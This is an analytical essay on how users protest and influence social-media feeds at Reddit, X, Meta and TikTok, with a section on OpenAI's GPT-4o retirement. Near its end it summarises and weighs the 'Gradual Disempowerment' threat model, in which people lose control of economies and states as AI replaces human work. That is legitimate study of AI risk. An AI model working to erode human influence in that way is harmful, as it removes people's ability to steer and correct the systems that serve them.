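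Others could avoid the home feed without leaving Reddit, but these routes are closing. Earlier in 2026 Reddit announced that it would retire r/all, a list of posts popular across the whole site (Slashdot, *Reddit Is Getting a 'For You' Feed*, 2026). In *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, Heer (2026) quotes plans to limit the site's older, simpler version to logged-in people who have used it in the past six months, and to end the remaining public API access in March 2027. Reddit blamed automated scraping for the end of RSS, so the closures are poor evidence that it wanted to push people into For You, though they do leave people with fewer ways to avoid it.

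### Why a fall in Reddit's users would prove little

Reddit has published no usage figures for the new feed, and its company-wide figures for July to September predate the general rollout. Daily users were unchanged from the previous quarter, with a 5 percent fall in the United States and a 3 percent rise elsewhere, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026).

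Reddit warned that daily users could fall by a low-double-digit percentage in the last quarter of 2026 because search engines were sending it fewer visitors. Huffman's main explanation was Google's AI answers, which give people less reason to click through. A 12 percent fall would mean about 15.6 million fewer daily users in the same quarter that Reddit introduced For You, and critics could easily blame the feed for a loss that Reddit expected from lower search traffic.

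That number could also hide a real effect. If the feed drove away another 1 percent, or 1.3 million people, the total would look much the same. Reddit also planned to test a login requirement in one or more countries that quarter, which could reduce use. Dolphin Research reported that Reddit has stopped publishing separate totals for logged-in and logged-out users, so outsiders can no longer exclude most of the people who arrive from a search and never see the home feed. Reddit could separate these causes with a holdout test, but it has not published one.

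### What Reddit conceded

By the end of October Reddit had acknowledged the complaints about sorting but had given no date for Hot's return. It also promised to experiment with more controls, such as hiding posts and asking to see less of something. The company said it had refined the design after hearing from its testers, but it is not known whether they persuaded it to remember people's choice of tab. As of early December, users have an optional setting that persists, and no further concession is known.

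### X favours people who follow each other

X announced its change on Monday 13 July. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the company had raised the visibility of a person's "mutuals", the people they follow who also follow them back. According to Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026), Bier said the algorithm had been missing data about mutuals, so friends had appeared less often in the replies, which had come to feel like a "battleground" full of strangers. Bier added that the change would help groups form around shared interests, and that many people had asked for it.

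Reports differ on what the change covered. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, describes a boost to replies, while Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, describes a boost to posts. The difference matters because some users later complained that their feeds had become repetitive, which a change to replies alone could hardly explain. Others responded that they liked the change.

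Both groups may have described their own feeds accurately. Suppose the change raises the number of posts from mutuals in a 40-post feed from 10 to 20.

| Mutuals who post that day | Average posts seen from each, before | Average posts seen from each, after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Someone with five active mutuals now sees each of them four times, which would soon feel repetitive, but someone with a hundred sees more friends and rarely sees the same one twice. The company could help the first person by limiting how often one account appears, while still favoring mutuals.

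X responded to the complaints by reviewing a small number of timelines. A review like that can confirm that a problem exists but is a poor way to measure how common it is. If 1 in 20 users had a repetitive feed and X looked at 20 timelines chosen at random, it would have a 36 percent chance of finding no repetitive feeds (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If it looked only at the timelines of people who had complained, it would probably find the problem but learn nothing about how common it was. It is not known how X chose the timelines or whether it adjusted the boost afterwards.

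### A repair is not a concession

On 15 July MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported that X had fixed a coding glitch that may have filled the main feed with accounts people did not follow. This was probably the same missing-data problem that Bier had described two days earlier. If so, X's users cannot count the fix and the boost to mutuals as separate victories.

The restoration of the data may not have been a victory for users, because a company that gives way to a protest gives up something it wanted. X had nothing to gain from leaving out data it meant to use, so it had reason to restore the data as soon as it found the mistake. Users' complaints may have helped X find it, which is the service Hirschman thought voice performed for a careless firm, but Bier said only that the company had noticed the gap. Even if complaints did lead X to the gap, that would show that users can inform the company,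 not that they can make it act against its interests.

Outsiders also have to take the word "glitch" on trust. A company can call an unpopular decision a mistake to save face, and outsiders would need to see the code from before the change to tell the difference.

Competition may also have prompted X's change, which came after Threads had been adjusting its own algorithm to build communities. This timing is weaker evidence of competition than Threads' quick copying of Bluesky's custom feeds in 2024. X gave a different explanation, and a preference for friends is too common an idea to trace to one rival.

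### The two disputes side by side

| Question | Reddit, October 2026 | X, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can users leave? | Individuals can, but would have to find or rebuild their communities elsewhere | Individuals can, but those with many mutuals have more to lose |
| Who is complaining? | Some users with the new feed; number unknown, moderators' views unknown | Some users with repetitive feeds, while others like the change; numbers unknown |
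| What do rivals offer? | Lemmy has similar forums; X and Threads have the same two-feed design; movement to any of them unknown | Threads and Bluesky offer similar services; movement to them because of this change unknown |
| What do usage data show? | Company-wide figures only; effect of the new feed unknown | Unknown |
| Will the concession last? | The choice of feed persists; no date for the return of Hot | Whether X made one after the complaints is unknown |

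### Likely outcomes

Reddit will probably keep For You. The people most annoyed by it can use the other tab, there is no known organised threat to leave, and managers have told investors how much they expect from a better feed. A reasonable estimate of the chance that For You is still available to most users in October 2027 is about 90 percent. Hot, or a close equivalent, is less likely to return by then, at perhaps 65 percent. Restoring it would take Reddit little effort and the company has acknowledged the complaints, but it has been simplifying the site all year.

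The first forecast would be wrong if Reddit withdrew For You or made it opt-in. An earlier warning might come if Reddit reported a fall in logged-in users, which it told investors had grown in the third quarter, or a holdout test in which people with the new feed visited less. Either result would put the feed in much more danger than any drop in visitors from Google.

X will probably keep favoring mutuals in its ranking in some form until July 2027, but there isn't enough evidence to put the probability above 75 percent. The company has a plausible reason to want this preference, and can make feeds less repetitive without removing it. But X changes its ranking often, and no public usage data show whether people stayed longer or left sooner. Whether the complaints achieved anything is a separate question, and there isn't yet enough evidence to answer it.

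Volunteers could check, without any help from X, whether the preference survives. Two people, one a mutual of somebody who had replied and the other a stranger to that person, would open the same post at the same time and note how high the reply appeared. Volunteers would need to repeat this with different pairs over a few hundred posts, because other differences between two accounts also affect the order. If replies ranked no higher on average for mutuals than for strangers, X would have dropped the preference or made it too weak to notice, and the forecast would be wrong.

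## What changes when AI runs the curation

X's managers could describe July's boost to mutuals in one sentence, which gave users something definite to like or dislike. Such changes may become rarer as companies leave more of the ranking to models that learn from behaviour. Machine learning has predicted people's likes and clicks for years, so the change is partly one of degree. But by late 2026 AI was also making some of the posts, interpreting users' written requests and, on a few services, building entire feeds from a description.

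### How much of the ranking AI runs

X has published the most detailed account. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, Elon Musk promised in January 2026 to release the code that recommends posts, and to release it again every four weeks with notes on what had changed. In documentation updated on 15 May, X (2026) explains that a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, ranks the "For You" feed. X adapted it from Grok-1, an early model behind the Grok chatbot. The model uses a record of what a person has liked, replied to and shared, and estimates how likely they are to take each of fifteen actions on each new post, from liking it to reporting it.

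X says it has removed every "hand-engineered feature" and most of its rules of thumb. But its staff still choose the weight of each predicted action, and the system adds up the weighted predictions much as in the parking example. Separate steps then adjust the scores of posts from accounts the person doesn't follow and lower the scores of authors who appear repeatedly. X could therefore respond to a protest about recommended content by changing one adjustment, without retraining the model.

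The documentation also helps explain July's dispute. The model scores each post without comparing it with the others, so it cannot detect a repetitive feed, and X relies on the separate step to handle repeated authors. If X still worked this way in July, users with repetitive feeds were asking X to strengthen a rule that its engineers controlled directly. The inputs listed in May also include data on mutual follows. This supports X's explanation that it had meant to use the data all along, but doesn't show whether the live system was receiving it.

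Published code reveals less when a model has learned its own rules. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says X's newer code is less transparent than it might seem. He notes that earlier versions showed a preference for Musk's posts. In a learned model, a similar preference could be spread over millions of numbers that nobody can interpret.

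Meta publishes descriptions of its systems instead of the code. Its *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes several models that work together and warns that the models and their inputs change frequently.

### Meta's plain-language controls

Ranking systems represent each post as an embedding, a list of numbers, and similar posts have similar lists. People can't interpret these numbers. In an essay reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Adam Mosseri explains that language models can now name a cluster of similar posts, such as "men's fashion". Instagram can then show people the interests it has inferred and let them make corrections.

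Meta introduced these controls in stages. *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the dates for Instagram. On Threads, users could write a public post beginning "Dear Algo", and Meta would adjust their feed for three days (Meta, 2026). Threads added a private version in June, according to WeRSM's *Your Social Feed Is Becoming Something You Can Negotiate*. Facebook's October version lets people describe what they want in their own words, and may ask a follow-up question when they mark a post "Not interested" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*).

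| Date | Service | What users could do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Instagram | Edit their topics for Reels, in a test |
| February 2026 | Threads | Make a public request that lasts three days |
| April 2026 | Instagram | Edit their topics for the Explore page |
| June 2026 | Instagram | Edit their topics for the main feed |
| June 2026 | Threads | Make a request in private |
| October 2026 | Facebook | Describe what they want in the main feed and Reels |

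The controls respond quickly but can mislabel a post. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* describes how its reporter added "snowboarding" to the list. The next time they opened Reels, the first clip was labeled "snowboarding" but showed freestyle skiing.

People also can't use a list of topics to ask for fewer posts from strangers, which many of Instagram's critics have wanted since 2022. Mosseri wrote in June that the company was working on support for requests about people, moods and types of content. Facebook's users can type any request, but the company decides which ones have an effect.

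### When instructions and behaviour conflict

Someone may ask for fewer disaster videos and then watch the next three to the end. Meta combines written instructions with its existing signals, according to *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026). Meta has not explained how much each counts. When "Dear Algo" launched, PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* noted that Meta had not disclosed how it weighed requests or how it handled conflicts between them.

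An invented example shows why the method matters. Suppose the system subtracts 0.10 from the score of every disaster video after the request.

| | Disaster video | Local news story |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| After the request | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| After the person watches several disaster videos | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.24 |

In the last row, the instruction still applies, but the disaster video is back on top because its predicted engagement has risen by as much as the instruction lowered its score. A filter would have removed the video regardless of its score. X uses both methods. Before the model scores anything, X removes posts containing words the person has muted. The chance that the person will mark a post "not interested" is only one of the fifteen predictions. People on X who doubt their self-control are therefore safer muting a word than marking posts "not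 interested".

Neither method is always better. A person who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind or may be acting on an impulse they will regret, and the system can't tell which from viewing time. Trattner would let users choose. A request to "show less" could adapt to later behaviour, but a one-month pause should last a month unless the user ends it. Trattner adds that TikTok tells users its topic controls do not remove a subject completely.

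### A test of TikTok's "Not Interested" button

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the best published test of how users' instructions compare with their behaviour in shaping a feed. The researchers used automated accounts on TikTok and gave each one an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by searching for the topic, watching 25 videos and then watching every related video among the next 200 in the main feed. They copied that viewing history to new accounts so they could treat accounts with the same history differently.

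In a first experiment on cooking, accounts that kept watching cooking videos got 30.5 percent cooking videos in their next recommendations. The share was 16 percent for accounts that skipped those videos and 4.75 percent for accounts that pressed "Not Interested" after each one. That last share was about as low as for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking, so the button works while someone keeps pressing it.

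Kaplan and colleagues then ran the main experiment five times for each topic. After 200 videos of skipping or pressing the button, some accounts went back to watching the topic while others kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a relapse when the accounts that went back received significantly more videos on the topic than the others.

| Topic | Runs in which the button beat skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after using the button |
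|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The topic returned in 5 of 15 runs despite explicit rejection over about 200 videos. That is much better than the 11 of 15 runs in which it returned after skipping, but someone trying to stop watching betting videos would want a firmer guarantee. The count also misses smaller increases. With 200 videos per account and the researchers' strict threshold, a rise from 10 betting videos to 24 would not have counted as a relapse.

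The accounts behaved more consistently than a person would, because they rejected every video on a single topic and never showed a new interest in its place. Many people may also never find the button, which TikTok puts behind a long press or in the "Share" menu. A button also differs from a written instruction, and no comparable test of Meta's plain-language controls appears to exist. Researchers could use the same design to test them by copying an account, writing the same request on each copy, and then having half the copies watch the rejected topic.

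### Leaving a feed of strangers

As the coordination example showed, a feed of strangers' videos should be easier to leave than a feed of friends. People already spend most of their Instagram time on Reels, so their contacts add little value to that part of the app.

Leaving a video app still has a downside because people send its videos to one another. Mosseri writes that Instagram's users share recommendations in private messages billions of times a day. Someone who moves to another video app can find plenty to watch but may have nobody to send it to.

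Stored personal data could create a different kind of lock-in. Suppose the old service's knowledge of a user makes its feed better by d, which the user loses by moving. The share of contacts who have to leave first rises from (v − q + c) ÷ 2v to

(v + d − q + c) ÷ 2v

If contacts are worth 2, a rival is better by 5 and the inconvenience of switching is 2, a user with d at zero leaves even if no contacts have left. If d is 4, the user waits until 75 percent of contacts have left. If d is more than 5, the user stays even after everyone else has left. Friends can agree to move together, but that doesn't transfer a user's data to the new service.

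The audit of TikTok suggests d is small for broad interests. After 25 videos from a search, between 38 and 45 percent of the next 200 were on the chosen topic, compared with 1.5 to 8.5 percent for accounts with no history. A rival that learned as fast could catch up in a few sittings, so the loss would be mostly a temporary nuisance.

Conversations with a chatbot may be harder to replace. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI features to choose posts and advertisements for them (Meta, 2025). More than a billion people a month were using its assistant when it announced the change. A person may have told the assistant about an illness, a house move or a new baby, which another company would take much longer to infer from viewing habits. But it is not known how much these conversations improve a feed, and some of the interests they reveal, such as prams, are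 temporary.

### Protests without a shared event

The large protests against Facebook in 2006, Digg in 2010 and Snapchat in 2018 each began with a visible change. Continuous adjustment removes that starting point. Suppose a company wants to raise recommended content from 15 posts in 100 to 30. If it does this overnight, its users all have the same complaint on the same day. If a model does it over 30 months, at a different pace for each person, the average feed gains one more recommended post per 200 each month. Few people would notice, and those who did might blame their own habits.

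Plain-language controls also turn a shared complaint into many separate requests. Managers learn far more about what is wrong from a written request than from a drop in visits. But if a million people privately ask Facebook for fewer videos, none of them knows about the others and journalists have nothing to report, so the company faces less pressure to act. Hutchinson expects hardly anyone to use Instagram's controls, but thinks that offering them has quietened complaints. This is one commentator's impression, though it fits how little-used settings have worked in the past.

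The public requests on Threads were an exception. Anyone could repost another user's "Dear Algo" message to apply it to their own feed, so a popular message would also have worked as a petition that immediately changed the feeds of those who reposted it. Trattner was still describing the public version in November, so the private version seems to have been added alongside it.

Voice about ranking is unlikely to disappear. Companies still redesign their apps, add tabs and remove options, and users still notice. Volunteers could also pool records of their feeds to detect a slow change that nobody could see alone. But this takes months of organised work, whereas one day's annoyance was enough to start Ben Parr's Facebook group.

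### AI-made posts and creators' leverage

In the earlier example, a creator who brought in $10 million a year could threaten a loss of only $1 million, because other videos would replace 90 percent of that revenue. If AI-made videos raised that share to 97 percent, the threatened loss would fall to $300,000.

The effect on collective bargaining could be larger. Twenty creators with 40 percent of viewing could together threaten a loss of $80 million when other videos replaced 60 percent of the lost viewing. If AI-made videos raised that share to 90 percent, the creators could threaten a loss of only $20 million, the same as their combined threat when they bargained separately before.

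All this assumes that viewers accept the replacements. ETCentric's *Meta Updates Recommendation Algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reports that by October 2025 enough Facebook users objected to "AI slop", as cheap AI-made posts are often called, that the company was urging them to press "Not Interested". In July 2025, Meta had said that Americans were spending over 20 percent more time on Facebook videos than a year earlier. Neither fact shows whether viewers reject AI-made posts, because complaints can come from a minority and the viewing figure doesn't separate AI-made videos from the rest. If many people did reject them, established human creators would become more valuable, because viewers would have more bad substitutes to sort through.

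The distinction between human and AI-made posts is also becoming less clear. A creator who uses AI to make videos three times as fast still has a name and a following to take elsewhere, unlike an anonymous account that posts similar clips. AI is therefore likely to weaken creators whose viewers come for the material before it weakens those whose viewers come for the person.

### Assistants that choose for the user

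An independent assistant could assemble one feed from several services, which would make a second account less trouble to keep. In the multi-homing example, the trouble of joining a rival was set at 2, and joining was worthwhile for people who expected to spend more than 40 percent of their time there. If an assistant reduced that figure to 0.5, joining would be worthwhile for anyone who expected to spend more than 10 percent of their time there.

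Early versions exist on Bluesky, which lets outside software read its posts. *What happens when social media users take back control?* (Schwarz, 2026) describes Bonsai, a tool that Princeton researchers tested with 15 users for an average of 12 days. The user describes the feed they want, a language model suggests accounts and topics, and the user edits the list and chooses whether to favour recent, popular or relevant posts. Most participants enjoyed the control but found that building a feed took a lot of effort.

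Part of the difficulty is that people do not know in advance what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe a feed. An AI interviewer then asked some of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the kinds of post to leave out. The others had similar instructions but revised their descriptions alone. Of those interviewed, 48 percent preferred the resulting feed to the one from their first description, 29 percent preferred the first and 23 percent had no preference. Those who revised alone were almost evenly split, so the benefit came from the questions rather than from a second try.

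These are short studies of people who agreed to spend time on their feeds. They show that an assistant can help someone describe a feed, but they do not show that many people would bother to do this or would keep using the result.

Access is a bigger obstacle. Bonsai depends on services such as Bluesky and Mastodon being open, while Reddit plans to end its remaining public API access in March 2027. A company that sells advertisements has good reason to keep out software that might skip them. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* urges the European Commission to interpret the Digital Services Act as a basis for letting users choose an outside curation service, but the Commission would have to adopt that reading.

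Even with access, users could come to depend on the assistant's owner instead of the platform. The owner would hold the record of their tastes and decide what counts as relevant. Users would gain most if they could take that record to a competing assistant.

### OpenAI and GPT-4o

A dispute over a chatbot shows how voice works when users can leave without needing their friends to follow. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model many people used in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. After strong protests it restored the old model for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work and preferred the older model's style.

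*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) identified two main grievances among users. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had come to regard it as a companion. It found that losing the choice between models turned these grievances into a protest about fairness. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified roughly 57,000 posts from the movement, called Keep4o. About 11 percent concerned collective action, and 10 percent concerned users' rights and AI governance.

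The subscribers were in a stronger position than most social network users. They paid OpenAI directly, so cancelling would reduce its revenue, and they could switch to a rival without losing any contacts. But no rival offered GPT-4o, which made leaving less attractive to people attached to that model and helps explain why so many protested first.

The concession was an optional setting for paying users, and GPT-5 remained the standard model for everyone else. The setting lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms the retirement and says developers could still use the model through the API.

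The 0.1 percent figure understates demand, because most people could not choose the model. If one in twenty users paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those with access, which is still a small minority for whom OpenAI would have had to keep maintaining the model. The episode suggests that protest can delay a change to an AI product when subscribers can leave, but that the company decides how long the delay lasts based on usage data. It may also be a poor guide to AI-run feeds, because GPT-4o had a name and a removal date, while a company can gradually change a ranking model that has no public name.

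### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without AI suddenly seizing power.

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
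3. As AI replaces that work, the need for people shrinks. Their deliberate acts also lose force, because they have less income to spend and less labour to withhold.
4. Where institutions already profit from harming people, AI will help them do so more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for instance when companies use new wealth to influence laws.
6. If all of these systems drift in the same direction, people could permanently lose the ability to affect what happens to them, and might not survive.

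Exit and voice are deliberate acts of the kind described in the second step. The other half of that step is the company's need for people, as when Reddit depended on its moderators' unpaid work in 2015. If AI wrote most posts and moderated the forums, a company would need people only for their attention. Advertisers pay for that attention because viewers have money to spend. In the game between users and a company, users whose presence was worth 3 to the company could force it to reverse a change worth 1. If their incomes fell so far that their presence was worth only 0.9, the company would keep the change even if they could all leave immediately.

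Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to experience culture increasingly through AI systems that select and interpret it for them. They accept that this need not be bad in itself, and that human culture might even flourish, but they worry that people would be less able to steer it.

### How strong are the replies?

The best reply for the near future is that competition still rewards companies for serving users. As long as attention earns money, a service that ignores its users risks losing them to one that doesn't. Threads' quick response to Bluesky in 2024 shows that even a small rival can put pressure on a larger service, and AI might increase that pressure by making new services cheaper to build. Mosseri argues that giving people more control is in Instagram's business interest.

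Companies mostly compete for users' time, which is why TikTok's success led Instagram to show its critics more of the videos they disliked. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that many companies tie employees' rewards to engagement, so a manager whose new control makes people happier but reduces their use may lose some of those rewards. Competition protects users well when a company stops trying to attract them, but much less well when it has become too good at holding their attention.

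Another reply is that AI gives people new ways to say what they want. Someone who couldn't write a ranking formula can now ask for fewer disaster videos, and an AI interviewer can help them work out what they mean. This gives users power only if the company has to follow their instructions. A request that the system can outweigh or the company can cancel is closer to what Frey and Schneider call affective voice than to a vote.

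Governments can also act when consumers cannot. Kulveit and colleagues answer that states may also come to depend less on their citizens as taxpayers and workers, and that rich companies can influence states. The Dutch order against Meta and Australia's new law are evidence that this has not yet happened, at least for feeds.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress slowed, companies might still need human workers, and the third step would fail. The assumption matters a great deal for the prediction about whole economies but less for feeds, because AI can already rank posts and produce passable videos.

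The history of feeds gives only limited support to the argument. Reddit used a rule about permissions, not AI, to remove its moderators' main leverage in 2024, and Facebook abolished its user votes in 2012. Companies can clearly reduce users' influence when they no longer need users' cooperation, but they were doing so before AI could replace anyone. These disputes do not test the claim that people could lose control of the economy or the state.

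### Predictions and tests

Each of these predictions depends on a condition that may not hold.

| Prediction | Condition | Test, and what would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| People will leave video feeds more easily than friends' feeds | A rival can learn their tastes quickly | Pay random groups to try a rival to each kind of feed for a month; as many stay with the friends' rival as with the video rival |
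| Stored data will keep people on a service | Its feed is noticeably better because of the data, and rivals can't import it | Let a random group take their data to a rival; they switch no more often than others |
| Protests will focus on redesigns and removals more than on ranking | Companies adjust ranking gradually and individually | Count large petitions of each kind from 2026 to 2029; the share about ranking doesn't fall |
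| Creators will lose bargaining power | Viewers accept AI-made posts | Withhold such posts from a random group; when popular creators leave, that group's viewing falls no further than everyone else's |
| More people will use several services | Assistants have access to them | Offer an assistant to a random group; its members open no more accounts than others |
| Companies will concede less to users | They need less of users' spending, posts and unpaid work | Compare similar complaints across services; those that rely most on AI concede just as often |

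Only the companies could run some of these tests, but outsiders could count petitions now and, with enough volunteers, run the experiments on video feeds and assistants. The last test is the weakest because services that rely heavily on AI will also differ from other services in size, age and how much competition they face.

The controls are easier to forecast. There is perhaps an 85 percent chance that in October 2027 Meta will still let Facebook users describe what they want in plain language, because the feature reduces engagement only slightly if few people use it and gives the company an answer to its critics. There is closer to a 20 percent chance that Meta will by then have publicly committed to keeping an excluded topic out of the feed, whatever the user watches afterwards, though a new legal requirement would raise that estimate considerably.
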